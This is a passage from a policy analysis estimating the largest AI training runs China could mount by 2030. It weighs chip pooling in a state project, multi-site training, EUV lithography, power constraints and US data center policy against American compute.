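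Faster growth would have a much bigger effect, but mostly at the end of 2030. In the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, Huawei makes 15 million H100e that year. Including other Chinese chipmakers and the output of earlier years, China would have about 32 million by December. A developer with the same share as before could then start a run of 6.4 × 10^27 operations, over four times as large as in the tightened scenario. The size of the largest possible run "by 2030" could therefore depend more on whether that means January or December than on whether the American government allows H200 sales.

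Rhodium Group's ratios give a rough check on these totals. If American AI data centers reach 100 GW by the end of 2030 and average 2 million H100e per gigawatt, China would have about 12 million H100e under a 17-fold gap, Rhodium Group's weak case, and 40 million under a fivefold gap. The cautious assumptions used here give about 18 million, which is closer to the weak case.

### Pooling chips in a state project

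The Chinese government could also gather chips for one developer, as Harithas suggested. Suppose it took half of the 7.5 million H100e in the tightened scenario and used them all for one run:

3.75 million × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^28 operations

This is more than seven times the original estimate and would reduce the American advantage to between 4- and 10-fold. Of the changes considered here, this one helps China the most, and it requires no additional chips.

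The government has some of the institutions and programs this would require. CSIS notes that in 2023 China created a Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also oversees semiconductor policy. A national program begun in 2022 is meant to pool computing power much as a grid pools electricity. CSIS also thinks China might hide a large cluster at an industrial site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter, and that Americans might not learn of a major advance until a year or two later.

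But pooling would leave every other Chinese company with fewer chips for its own work. Chips from different makers also need different software and run at different speeds, so engineers would struggle to use half the country's stock in one run. The government could more easily get a larger run by favoring one company. Doubling the leading developer's share to 40% would double its largest run to 3 × 10^27.

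### Training across several sites

A developer with enough chips also needs a data center large enough to house them. Running 500,000 H100e at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus would take between 1 and 1.9 GW. Cottier estimates that the campus has up to 286 MW for AI equipment and expects the campus to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 data centers in China with a total of about 24 GW, or around 24 MW per site.

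If the largest site available to one developer held only 250,000 H100e, the largest run in the tightened scenario would be half as big. Splitting the run between two sites would bring it back to 1.5 × 10^27, minus the computation lost while chips waited for data from the other site. CSIS reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centers. Exchanging results between sites less often can reduce the waiting, but it can also make training less effective.

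Multi-site training matters more in the other two scenarios. In the second, 3 million of the 13 million H100e are abroad, so a developer would have to link sites in different countries to use all its chips in one run. In the third, the largest run would need about 3 GW even if it used only H200s, more power than China is likely to have at one site soon.

### A breakthrough in lithography

A Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine would eventually let SMIC make denser chips. CSIS describes reports that Huawei was testing a prototype that, like ASML's machines, fires lasers at tin droplets. Huawei reportedly aimed to use it to make 5-nanometer chips by 2026 and mass-produce them in 2027. It is also said to be exploring a second method based on electron beams.

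Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines to have much effect until after 2030. Huawei's published plans support this forecast, since its chips through the Ascend 970 in 2028 use processes based on older lithography. If Huawei expected EUV in volume by 2027, it would probably have planned better chips for 2028.

Even early success with EUV would change the 2030 estimates fairly little. If Chinese factories were using EUV in volume by the start of 2029, and every chip made that year had twice the computing power for the same amount of memory, Chinese companies would make about 3.9 million more H100e that year. This would raise the total in the tightened scenario from 7.5 to 11.4 million and the largest run by half, to 2.3 × 10^27. Memory would still limit the number of chips. The benefit would be much greater in the early 2030s, when Chinese companies could have several years' worth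 of chips made with EUV.

### When power would start to limit China

Electricity would first become a serious problem if China legally bought chips in large numbers. The 12 million H200s would need about 24 GW at 2 kilowatts each, as much as all of China's data centers have today. The 7.5 million Chinese and older chips would need another 16 to 28 GW at Horinger's efficiency, though newer chips should use less. Chips rented abroad would use other countries' electricity.

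Spread over three years, that is about 13 to 17 GW a year, a fifth to a quarter of the growth in Chinese power demand that officials expect. The national grid could supply it, but building and connecting enough data centers would be difficult, especially in the computing hubs where grid capacity is already short. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese companies can build a 100-megawatt data center in 12 months. They would need to build 130 to 170 of those a year, or a smaller number of very large ones.

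If export controls are tightened, power is unlikely to limit Chinese training runs before late 2030. It could become the limit then if memory production follows Epoch AI's optimistic path, because new chips would arrive faster than utilities could easily connect them.

### American data center policy

The gap also depends on how fast American developers can build. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the United States will keep a substantial lead in data center capacity through 2030. The 118 GW forecast is about twice the 56 GW that Everlyn and colleagues expect at the end of 2026.

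DIGITIMES's companion commentary, *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026), treats American policy as the main uncertainty. It describes electricity supply and local government as major constraints, and cites Democrat Gina Hinojosa's victory in the November election for governor of Texas. Texas has been one of the easier places to build, but grid connections and environmental reviews had already delayed projects there, and her win adds doubt about future policy.

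A slower American build-out would narrow the gap only if it affected the largest sites, whose owners can outbid other companies for power. If the largest site opened a year late, its run would have less power, by a factor of about 2.2. With tighter controls on China, the American run would then be 14 to 35 times larger than China's, instead of 30 to 80 times.

China might not welcome that delay. *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a slower American build-out could hurt China's economy more than it would help China strategically. Hardware exports have supported China's economic growth this year, and much of the demand comes from American data centers.
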